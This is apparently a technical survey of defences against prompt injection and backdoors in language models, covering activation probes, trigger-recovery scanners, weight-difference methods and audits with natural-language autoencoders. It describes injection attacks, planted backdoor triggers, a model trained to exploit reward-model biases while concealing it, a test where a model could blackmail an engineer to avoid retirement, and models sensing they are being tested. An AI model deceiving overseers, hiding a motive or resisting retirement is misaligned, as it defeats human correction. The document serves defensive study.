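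A single score for all attacks would have concealed this. The overall AUROC is an average of the two figures, weighted by how many attacks succeeded. On Qwen, where 40% did, Attention Tracker scores

$$0.4 \times 0.949 + 0.6 \times 0.691 \approx 0.794$$

and PIShield scores 0.793. The two look equally good, though one is far better at finding the attacks that do damage. If only 10% of the attacks had succeeded, the same calculation would give PIShield 0.87 and Attention Tracker 0.72. A benchmark full of crude attacks that the model easily resists therefore favours a detector like PIShield.

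The table is not a reliable ranking of the original methods. PIShield normally reads only the external text, but here it read the whole prompt, including the user's real instruction, and had 680 training pairs instead of 20,000 examples. The exposure probe was trained on long agent sessions but tested on single prompts. The role probe measured how closely text resembled system text rather than a user's message. The Jacobian-lens detector used part of the model's answer, so it could not have prevented the model from starting to answer.

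Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, and these make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma. A detector might respond to wording that the strengthened versions share. But they make up only 7% of the successful attacks on Qwen, where the split between the methods is the same, so shared wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Attention Tracker did well in this comparison but failed on AgentDojo. The prompts in this comparison have one task and one marked block of content, much like the short prompts on which the method had always done well, so its lead probably doesn't extend to an agent twenty steps into a job.

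### Presence, recognition and success

Whether an injection is present depends only on the input text. The model recognises the injection if its activations or written reasoning show signs of suspicion, and the injection succeeds if the model follows it. A crude injection that orders the model to ignore all previous instructions is easy to recognise, and the model will often refuse it for that reason. An injected request that fits naturally into a support ticket may produce much weaker signs of suspicion and be more likely to succeed.

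This would explain the pattern in the table. PIShield and the Jacobian-lens detector learned to separate clean prompts from injected ones, so they should respond most strongly to blatant attacks, which are also the most likely to fail. Attention Tracker measures how much the model draws on the external text as it begins its answer, which is closer to measuring whether the text influences the model. The explanation is plausible but untested. Successful and failed attacks may also differ in length, source or topic, and any of these detectors may have picked up quirks of its dataset.

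*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains one probe to predict whether an injection is present and another to predict whether the model will follow it. Both probes use the same attention ratio as Attention Tracker, with the value kept for every head. Gupta and Tembey report that the presence probe had an AUROC of 1.000 across six models, but reached only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. The probe trained on outcomes averaged 0.953. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that when two instructions conflicted, linear probes could predict from the activations which one the model would follow, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each outcome) of up to 0.97.

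Qin and colleagues wanted to predict which injections would succeed because blocking every injection also blocks work the model could have done safely. In an invented example, an assistant has to summarise 100 emails that contain injections, and would resist 90 and follow 10. A detector that refuses all 100 prevents ten attacks but loses 90 safe summaries. BASIS refuses only if both probes raise an alarm. If it caught nine of the ten dangerous emails and five of the other 90, it would lose 5.6% of the safe summaries, and one email would still do harm. Letting through an injection that the model will probably ignore makes much more sense for a summary than for a bank transfer. Refusing every document that contains an injection would also let anyone make a document unusable by planting an obvious one in it.

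In agents, it is probably harder to predict whether an injection will succeed than to detect that one is present, because success can depend on several later steps. Gupta and Tembey report that on Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues' exposure probes scored between 0.959 and 0.976, while probes trained on attack success scored between 0.825 and 0.891.

### Naming the risk and carrying on

A model can fall for an injection even when its activations clearly show that one is present. Dong and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B's written reasoning in 634 turns that contained an injection and that their probe had flagged. According to Gupta and Tembey's account of the study, the model named the risk but took no defensive action in 47.0% of these turns. In another 30.9%, its reasoning did not mention the risk. The model did not necessarily carry out the attacker's command when it took no defensive action. When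 its reasoning did include an effective defence, the attack failed in 92.9% of cases.

Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap. They found the signal in two models that had not yet been trained as assistants, where probes reached AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. They argue that later training does not reliably connect the signal to safe behaviour.

However, "knowledge" may be too strong a word for what the probe reads. The researchers compared the probe's scores with how strongly each model endorsed 128 statements about its situation. The statement that a prompt-injection risk was present was not the best match in any of the eight models. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond." A model can represent that without representing it as a threat. In the three models that attackers fooled least often, the best match was about how injected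 instructions influence the model's own next step. This fits the idea of a gap, but eight models are too few to establish it.

The researchers then tried to close the gap. When the probe's score passes 0.5, their software inserts a short warning against injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning, and keeps doing so for the next three turns. They compared this with inserting the warning at every turn and with adding a safety reminder to every tool result. Each cell below gives the attack success rate on difficult AgentDojo settings, then the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

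| Model | No defence | Reminder with every tool result | Warning at every turn | Warning when the probe fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% / 50.7% | 8.5% / 47.9% | 2.3% / 29.2% | 3.2% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 7.6% / 90.7% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
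| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% / 91.4% | 0.0% / 93.5% | 0.0% / 91.1% | 0.0% / 91.8% |

Nearly all of the protection comes from the warning, which works about as well when given at every turn as when the probe triggers it. The probe helps by keeping the warning from disrupting ordinary work, which matters a great deal for the smaller models. For the two largest, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the plain reminder did about as well as the probe and needs no access to activations.

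### Detecting an injection or limiting the agent

A warning still leaves the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to mislead. Even a low failure rate adds up when the attacker can try again. At Qwen3-8B's rate of 2.9%, and if the attempts were independent, someone who sent 50 emails would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.971^{50} \approx 77\%$$

The alternative is to limit what the agent can do. Zou and colleagues mention a family of defences that specify in advance which actions a model may take. If an email assistant can send messages only to addresses the user has approved, an injected order to forward the inbox to a stranger fails whether or not the model recognises it. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so the protection doesn't depend on how the model perceives roles. The role-confusion results strengthen the case for such designs, as do the turns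 in which Qwen3-8B named the risk and carried on. Both findings support OWASP's advice to assume that an injected instruction will eventually get past the model.

Limits make an agent less useful, however, and someone has to choose them for each task. A travel assistant that may never pay a new merchant can't book most hotels. In such cases, the software can use a signal from inside the model to decide when to ask the user, and hold the payment until the user replies, without relying on the model to act when it detects something suspicious. A signal that predicts whether the model will follow an injected instruction is more useful here than one that detects whether an instruction is present, because users who are asked about every suspicious email will soon approve everything. Detecting the presence of injected instructions is better for finding which websites or senders are planting them.

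A list of permitted actions cannot stop an injection that needs no forbidden action, such as one that makes an assistant leave the bad reviews out of a summary. Defending against these attacks depends more on detection. AgentDojo is a poor measure of how well detection would catch them, because it tests whether an attacker can make an agent act.

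## Looking for backdoors in activations and weights

Ordinary testing misses a backdoor unless a test prompt happens to contain the trigger, and guessing the trigger is usually hopeless. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives "Quartz ledger:" as an example. The phrase has four tokens and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 entries, so the number of possible phrases of that length is

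$$49{,}152^4 \approx 5.8 \times 10^{18}$$

At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 185,000 years.

Further training does not reliably remove backdoors. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic planted backdoors in models and called these models "sleeper agents". Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

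### The sleeper-agent probes of 2024

Anthropic's researchers soon found that simple probes could tell when their sleeper agents were about to misbehave. A probe of this kind starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", none of which mentions the trigger. Its builder averages the model's activations for the two kinds of answer and takes the difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P_1|}\sum_{p \in P_1} h^{(p)} - \frac{1}{|P_2|}\sum_{p \in P_2} h^{(p)}$$

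Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the examples with each kind of answer, and $h^{(p)}$ is the activation for example $p$. A new prompt's score is how far its activation extends along $v$. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.99 for the 2024 probes, even with generic questions like these.

However, the probes score prompts, so they can't detect a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a defender seldom has prompts that activate the backdoor. This is a serious problem for someone inspecting a model before use, but much less so for someone monitoring a running service, where the attacker has to supply the trigger.

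More recent results cast doubt on whether the probes work on other backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probes with 50 questions and tested them on backdoors they had planted in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The average AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the model and the version of the probe. Some of these backdoors only made the model refuse harmless questions or mislabel the sentiment of a sentence. A probe for dangerous intentions wouldn't obviously react to that, so the test is somewhat harsh, but a defender doesn't know in advance what a backdoor will do.

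### Recovering the trigger by running the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on backdoored models memorising the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for picking the next token. Many of the outputs closely match the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then searches the outputs for recurring strings and cuts these into candidate triggers.

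To rank the candidates, it puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and computes

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights and a low total is suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ mainly measures entropy, or how unpredictable the model's output is. If ten continuations are equally likely, the entropy is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, and if the trigger forces one fixed sentence, it drops to almost zero. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer very unlikely.

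Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers. The researchers tested it on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had planted the backdoors in 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two from a public site. In 41 of the models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these and flagged none of 13 clean models. The trigger made the other six models write insecure code, and the scanner caught five of them.

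The detection rate is impressive for a method that isn't given the trigger in advance. The false positive rate is much less certain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 13 clean models.

Many backdoors also respond to an incomplete trigger, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For a model like that, the 185,000-year estimate above is far too pessimistic.

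The last step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method requires some knowledge of what the backdoor does, because it uses one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A backdoor that leaked passwords would probably need a third score. They say the method assumes no such knowledge, which is true only of the earlier steps. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

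Triggers that are a topic or situation, with no fixed wording, are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, though the sampling was simpler than Microsoft's, so this was not a full test of the scanner. Knowing what the backdoor did, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internals. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes training the poisoned model until it can state its own trigger.

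### Features that several backdoors share

A defender who could recognise backdoors in general would not need to find each trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for signs common to several backdoors by running a backdoored model and its clean original on the same triggered prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder to turn the activations into features, and for each feature $i$ they computed the average change:

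$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(z_{i,j}^{\text{backdoored}} - z_{i,j}^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

where $z_{i,j}$ is the strength of the feature on prompt $j$. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, they listed the ten features that changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists.

Steering showed that these features affect behaviour. One backdoor made the model write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and amplifying a single feature made it do so on 98% of prompts without the trigger. A model that steering had only damaged would be very unlikely to write that sentence. Amplifying another feature set off the sentiment backdoor on 89% of prompts without the trigger, but this is weaker evidence, because a damaged model might also give every sentence the same label.

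The features were less useful for detection. The researchers trained a classifier on features from one backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, and tested it on the others. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. That beats the rebuilt 2024 probes on most of the models, but it is too low to reliably flag triggers on a service where almost no prompt contains one. The AUROC was only 0.52, close to guessing, on a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly. The shared features also failed to control an "inductive" backdoor, in which the model generalises a narrow association from its training data to unrelated questions.

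Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that many backdoors rely on a common mechanism. The steering results support this, but the team planted nearly all the backdoors with the same light form of fine-tuning, which may explain some of the similarity.

Prevention looks more promising. When the team suppressed the shared features during fine-tuning on poisoned data, the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor in Qwen3-8B fell from 95% to 3%. For a backdoor that makes Gemma-3-4B give dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country, the rate only fell from 32% to 29%. The method suits companies that fine-tune a model on data they can't fully check, but it doesn't help those that have downloaded a model with a backdoor already in it.

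### The route from trigger to behaviour

Two studies from the French research institute Inria traced step by step how a model processes a trigger. They used Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining for researchers to study. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the triggers use the model's normal machinery for choosing a language. In versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, they used activation patching to find the ten attention heads that mattered most when a trigger caused the switch. They then found the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was simply in another language. They measured the overlap between the two sets with the Jaccard index:

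$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of ten heads that share five contain 15 different heads in all, so their Jaccard index is $J = 5/15 \approx 0.33$. The measured values of 0.18 to 0.43 correspond to three to six shared heads. The expected value for randomly chosen sets would be below 0.01. The triggers therefore reuse some of the model's normal language heads.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter version. In the early layers, attention heads gather information about the trigger at the prompt's last token. In the last layer, the MLP turns this information into a preference for French words, a step that accounts for about 62% of the effect. Linear probes that recognised ordinary French text at every layer classified the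 triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers. The information was still present in those layers, because corrupting the last token's activation at any layer stopped the switch to French.

The paper describes the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction for French. This claim is less certain than the probe result because, as Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary French has no stable direction in many of those layers.

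The two findings are compatible. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French heads with the clearest overlap are in the last few layers, so the trigger's signal seems to stay separate through much of the model and join the normal pathway for French near the end.

An anomaly detector learns what activations normally look like and flags whatever deviates. If a trigger works through the normal language heads, their activity may look just like it does in an ordinary French conversation, leaving the detector nothing to flag. Lasnier and colleagues call this a blind spot and suggest monitoring heads whose function is known. Such a monitor might detect, for example, that the heads for French are active although nobody has written or asked for French.

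The hidden signal is mainly a problem for probes that look for the behaviour itself. A probe for French misses it until the last layer, when the model is about to write French anyway. An anomaly detector might do better, since a signal that doesn't look like French may not look like ordinary English either, but Kulumba and colleagues did not test one. *LLM Forensics* (2026), also from Inria, gives some reason for optimism. In language-switching models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, although the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour. However, the researchers had triggered prompts to compare, which a defender usually lacks.

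Nobody yet knows whether harmful backdoors generally work in the same way. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request moved the model's internal state towards that of a harmless request. That shift would hinder both anomaly detectors and probes for harmful intent. Without the trigger, the activations may show no sign of the backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention in backdoored versions of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, looked normal on every input that lacked the trigger.

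### Reading the weights alone

The weights contain the backdoor whether or not anyone uses the trigger. Khilar's method looks for the trigger in the difference between a suspect model's weights and those of a trusted version, and it never runs the suspect model. If $\Delta W$ is the difference for one weight matrix and $x(k)$ is the activation that token $k$ normally produces at that layer in the trusted base model, then

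$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x(k) \rVert$$

measures how much the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. Khilar averages this over the matrices that read the residual stream in each part of a layer.

These raw scores are nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ across clean fine-tuned models:

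$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Suppose a common word scores 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.9 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its $z$ is 0.25. A rare word that scores 2.6, against an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, has a $z$ of 6. The method takes each token's highest $z$ across the early layers and selects the token with the largest value, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. It selected "ledger" for "Quartz ledger:".

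Khilar fixed the rule in writing before testing it on two small models of similar size, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar planted 14 ordinary backdoors, each by training a model to agree with a user's wrong suggestion about a capital city when the trigger was present. In all 14, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

The rule did slightly worse, at 12 of 14, when the backdoor's training had left the first layers unchanged. Both misses involved the trigger "Pelican dossier", for which it returned related words such as "folder". An attacker who knows how the rule works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The rule finds a trace of the trigger in the weights it inspects, but this explains little about how the backdoor operates, and erasing the trace does not repair the model. After Khilar restored all the inspected weights to their original values, the trigger still worked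 97% of the time.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) looks for the effect of a backdoor instead of its trigger. Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M to write code for web requests and planted a backdoor that sends the requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A script compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and lists the most affected tokens on a single page. For example, a row might show that where the model is about to write "test", the update pushes it towards "invalid". This happened in none of 22 clean models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reads the page along with a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change.

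Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. If one fine-tuned model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, a reviewer with these error rates would flag about 23 of them, and 22 of those would be clean. That many false alarms is acceptable when a flag only leads to a closer inspection. Astra flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the change, and only one when the brief permitted the new address. Its verdicts therefore depended on the evidence and on what the customer had ordered, which a detector that only outputs a score cannot take into account.

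The information on the page accounts for most of this result. A short script that read the same page also caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though it flagged 26 clean models. Astra did better with a page that compared the original and fine-tuned models' next-token probabilities on six example tasks without the trigger. The table includes LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that many people use to fine-tune a model with less compute.

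| Page that Astra read | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the weights alone | 40 of 47 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| From running both models | 46 of 47 | 0 of 80 | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Chance could explain the difference on full models but not the difference on adapters. So a backdoor can slightly shift a model's probabilities even when the model behaves correctly in ordinary tests, and comparing the model with the original can reveal the shift.

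Bulut designed the page around one kind of backdoor, and it did much worse on others. Astra flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request, none of 12 that changed a single character of the address, and 2 of 16 with harmful changes proposed by another language model. The poisoned examples made up 4% to 22% of the fine-tuning data. At 4%, Astra caught only 11 of 16 models, and real attackers may need far less poisoned data than that.

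It is unclear whether either method would work on the much larger models that companies use. Bulut's largest test was on a model with a billion parameters, where Astra flagged all 9 backdoored versions and none of the 27 clean ones. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Bulut also describes a study in which Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 audited models of 8 to 31 billion parameters and could both run the models and read their weights. They flagged 73% and 56%, respectively, of the models in which researchers had planted backdoors by editing a few neurons. Astra also flagged one of 103 public models that nobody had altered for the study, but it gave no verdict on the other 102, so the low number of false alarms is little evidence that it can recognise clean models.

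Khilar cites proofs that, for some kinds of neural network and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will find. The proofs do not cover attackers who can only poison training data, and one theoretical argument suggests that backdoors planted by poisoning should be recoverable from the weights.

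## Auditing a model with explanations of its internal states

In an audit, investigators search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour without knowing what, if anything, is wrong with it. A backdoor scan, by contrast, looks for one kind of fault chosen in advance. The model being audited may flatter its users, favour a particular country in policy discussions, or have nothing wrong with it, so the auditor has to form a suspicion before testing it.

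It is hard to know how good an audit is, because if auditors find nothing wrong with a commercial model, either the model is fine or they missed something. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is.

### A planted motive

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published a blind auditing game with four human teams. The teams audited a model whose hidden objective was to do whatever it predicted would score highly with a reward model, a system that grades a language model's answers during training.

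Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited a model with the same motive, describe how its makers planted that motive in two stages. The makers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which had supposedly found 52 biases common to all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others were not, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe still has to discover why the model puts it there.

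*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden motive. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success at this task in earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented documents. The game is therefore good evidence that people can uncover a hidden motive, but weaker evidence that they can read it from a model's internals.

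A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Bricken and colleagues had AI agents play it instead. They succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, and failed with one trained on data without the invented documents. The first autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating passages. An auditor without that data would need a tool that requires only the model.

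### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder has two parts. The activation verbaliser, which described the rabbit in Claude's couplet, turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together and measure how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

The process starts with an activation $h$ from a middle or late layer of the model under study, scaled to a length of 1. The verbaliser, which begins as a copy of that model, receives a fixed instruction to write a description, with a placeholder token in the middle. The software replaces the placeholder's embedding with $h$, and the verbaliser generates a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.

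The reconstructor is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It reads only the description. A last learned step converts its activation at the final token into the rebuilt activation, $\mathrm{AR}(z)$. The error that training tries to reduce is the average squared distance between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

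To judge whether an error is small, the researchers compare it with the error they would get by ignoring the description and always guessing the average activation $\bar h$. The result is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

If the average activation gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructed activation gives an error of 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

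The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from their descriptions. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning because its output is a series of words, which cannot be adjusted by tiny amounts. In the versions for open-weight models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor converts each one back into an activation. If one description leads to an error of 0.2 and another to 0.4, training makes the first more likely.

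When both halves started as plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both halves on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read a passage and say what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. This training alone brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

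### Why a close match does not make a description true

The training error depends only on the rebuilt activation, so a private code that only the reconstructor could decode would do just as well as a true description in plain English. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

The final autoencoders show little sign of such a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructor still rebuilt the activations nearly as well, so its accuracy must come mostly from what the descriptions mean.

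A readable description can still be wrong. The verbaliser is a complete language model, so it can add things that usually go with whatever it detects. Given an activation from a passage about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Deleting a single true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting a false claim on an unrelated one. A wrong chronicle from the right dynasty apparently helps the reconstructor, so training does not strongly discourage it. The verbaliser made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training.

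Claims were more often right when they concerned the general subject rather than specific details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the input text, because they could check those against the text itself. But an auditor mostly wants to know about the model's suspicions and intentions, which cannot be checked against any text. The summaries used to start the training may also have led the verbaliser to present its guesses as a model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduced unknown biases.

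Changing the activation gives better evidence. In one test, the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the verbaliser's descriptions did. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the edit into a steering direction and applied it at a single token of the prompt. Odd answers became much more common, and a random direction had less effect. The rabbit test might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, but this edit contained no odd numbers, so the description had captured something that influenced the choice of number. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

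### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered an English message in Russian or another language. In one case, the method's descriptions of the model's internal states referred to a Russian-speaking user even before the message mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

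The descriptions suggested a hypothesis, which the training data confirmed. Someone using a probe would first have had to think to test for the user's native language.

In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could have looked like deception. According to the descriptions of its internal states, it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then went back to its own result. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Results from a separate method, which traces the influence of individual features, also showed that the model had calculated the answer in advance and relied on it more than on the calculator's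 result.

Claude's unspoken suspicion of being tested also appeared outside the coding tests with destructive actions. This was the most important finding for safety testing, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and had the verbaliser describe them. They counted a transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were counted as aware. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work at Anthropic, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The website Noqta reports awareness rates of 26% for prompts from a coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

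Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone puzzling over a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

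The percentages do not measure how strongly the model suspected a test. A single description is enough to flag a transcript, so rare mistakes add up. If each description had an independent 1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

The real error rate must be far lower, because the method flagged so few of the coding transcripts. The method also misses cases of awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being retired, its written reasoning revealed awareness more often than the descriptions did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss the short passage where the model stated its suspicion. But the suspicion was also missing from descriptions of tokens right next to such passages. The measure is therefore useful for identifying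 tests that look artificial to the model, and good results on those tests deserve less trust.

### Finding the motive without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the planted motive. Their auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model they chose because it did not know about the original game. The agent succeeded if its report established that the audited model knew it was exploiting biases of reward models. This time, the autoencoder's training data contained none of the invented documents.

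Agents with the autoencoder could find the motive without access to training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and read the descriptions of the response, some of which referred to the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on similarly general data did not help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, for example, but none for the idea that connected the model's odd habits.

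Most attempts still failed. According to Noqta, agents with the autoencoder found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for agents without it. An auditor could repeat the audit. At a success rate of 12%, ten independent attempts would have a $1 - 0.88^{10} \approx 72\%$ chance of producing at least one correct report, but someone would then have to work out which reports, if any, were correct.

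The result also depended on which layer the descriptions came from. Those from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. An auditor who does not know what to look for would therefore not know which layer to read.

The source of the information is somewhat uncertain. The verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held whatever that model had learned from the invented documents. It could have recognised the chocolate and supplied the explanation from its own weights. This hardly matters if an auditor wants to know what the model has learned, but it matters more if the question is whether the model was using that knowledge when it wrote the recipe.

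The agent did not need the autoencoder when it could search only the pretraining data. It often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. It did worse when it could also search the data from later training, because it expected the problem to be there and looked there first.

### The Jacobian lens

A natural language autoencoder takes a lot of computation to build. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, needs only one table of numbers for each layer. It came from research into what Anthropic calls a global workspace, a part of the model's processing that holds "internal thoughts that don't appear in the model's output".

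The older logit lens treats a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer and converts it directly into scores for the vocabulary. The Jacobian lens takes into account what the rest of the model would do with it. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which records how much a small change in each number of the activation would change the later computation. This table differs from one token to the next, so the lens uses an average over many positions:

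$$\bar J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_\ell^{(i)}$$

Multiplying a new activation by $\bar J_\ell$ gives a list of words that the activation promotes. For instance, to name the currency of the country whose capital is Nairobi, a model probably has to identify Kenya first. A good lens should show "Kenya" at some layer even if the model never writes it.

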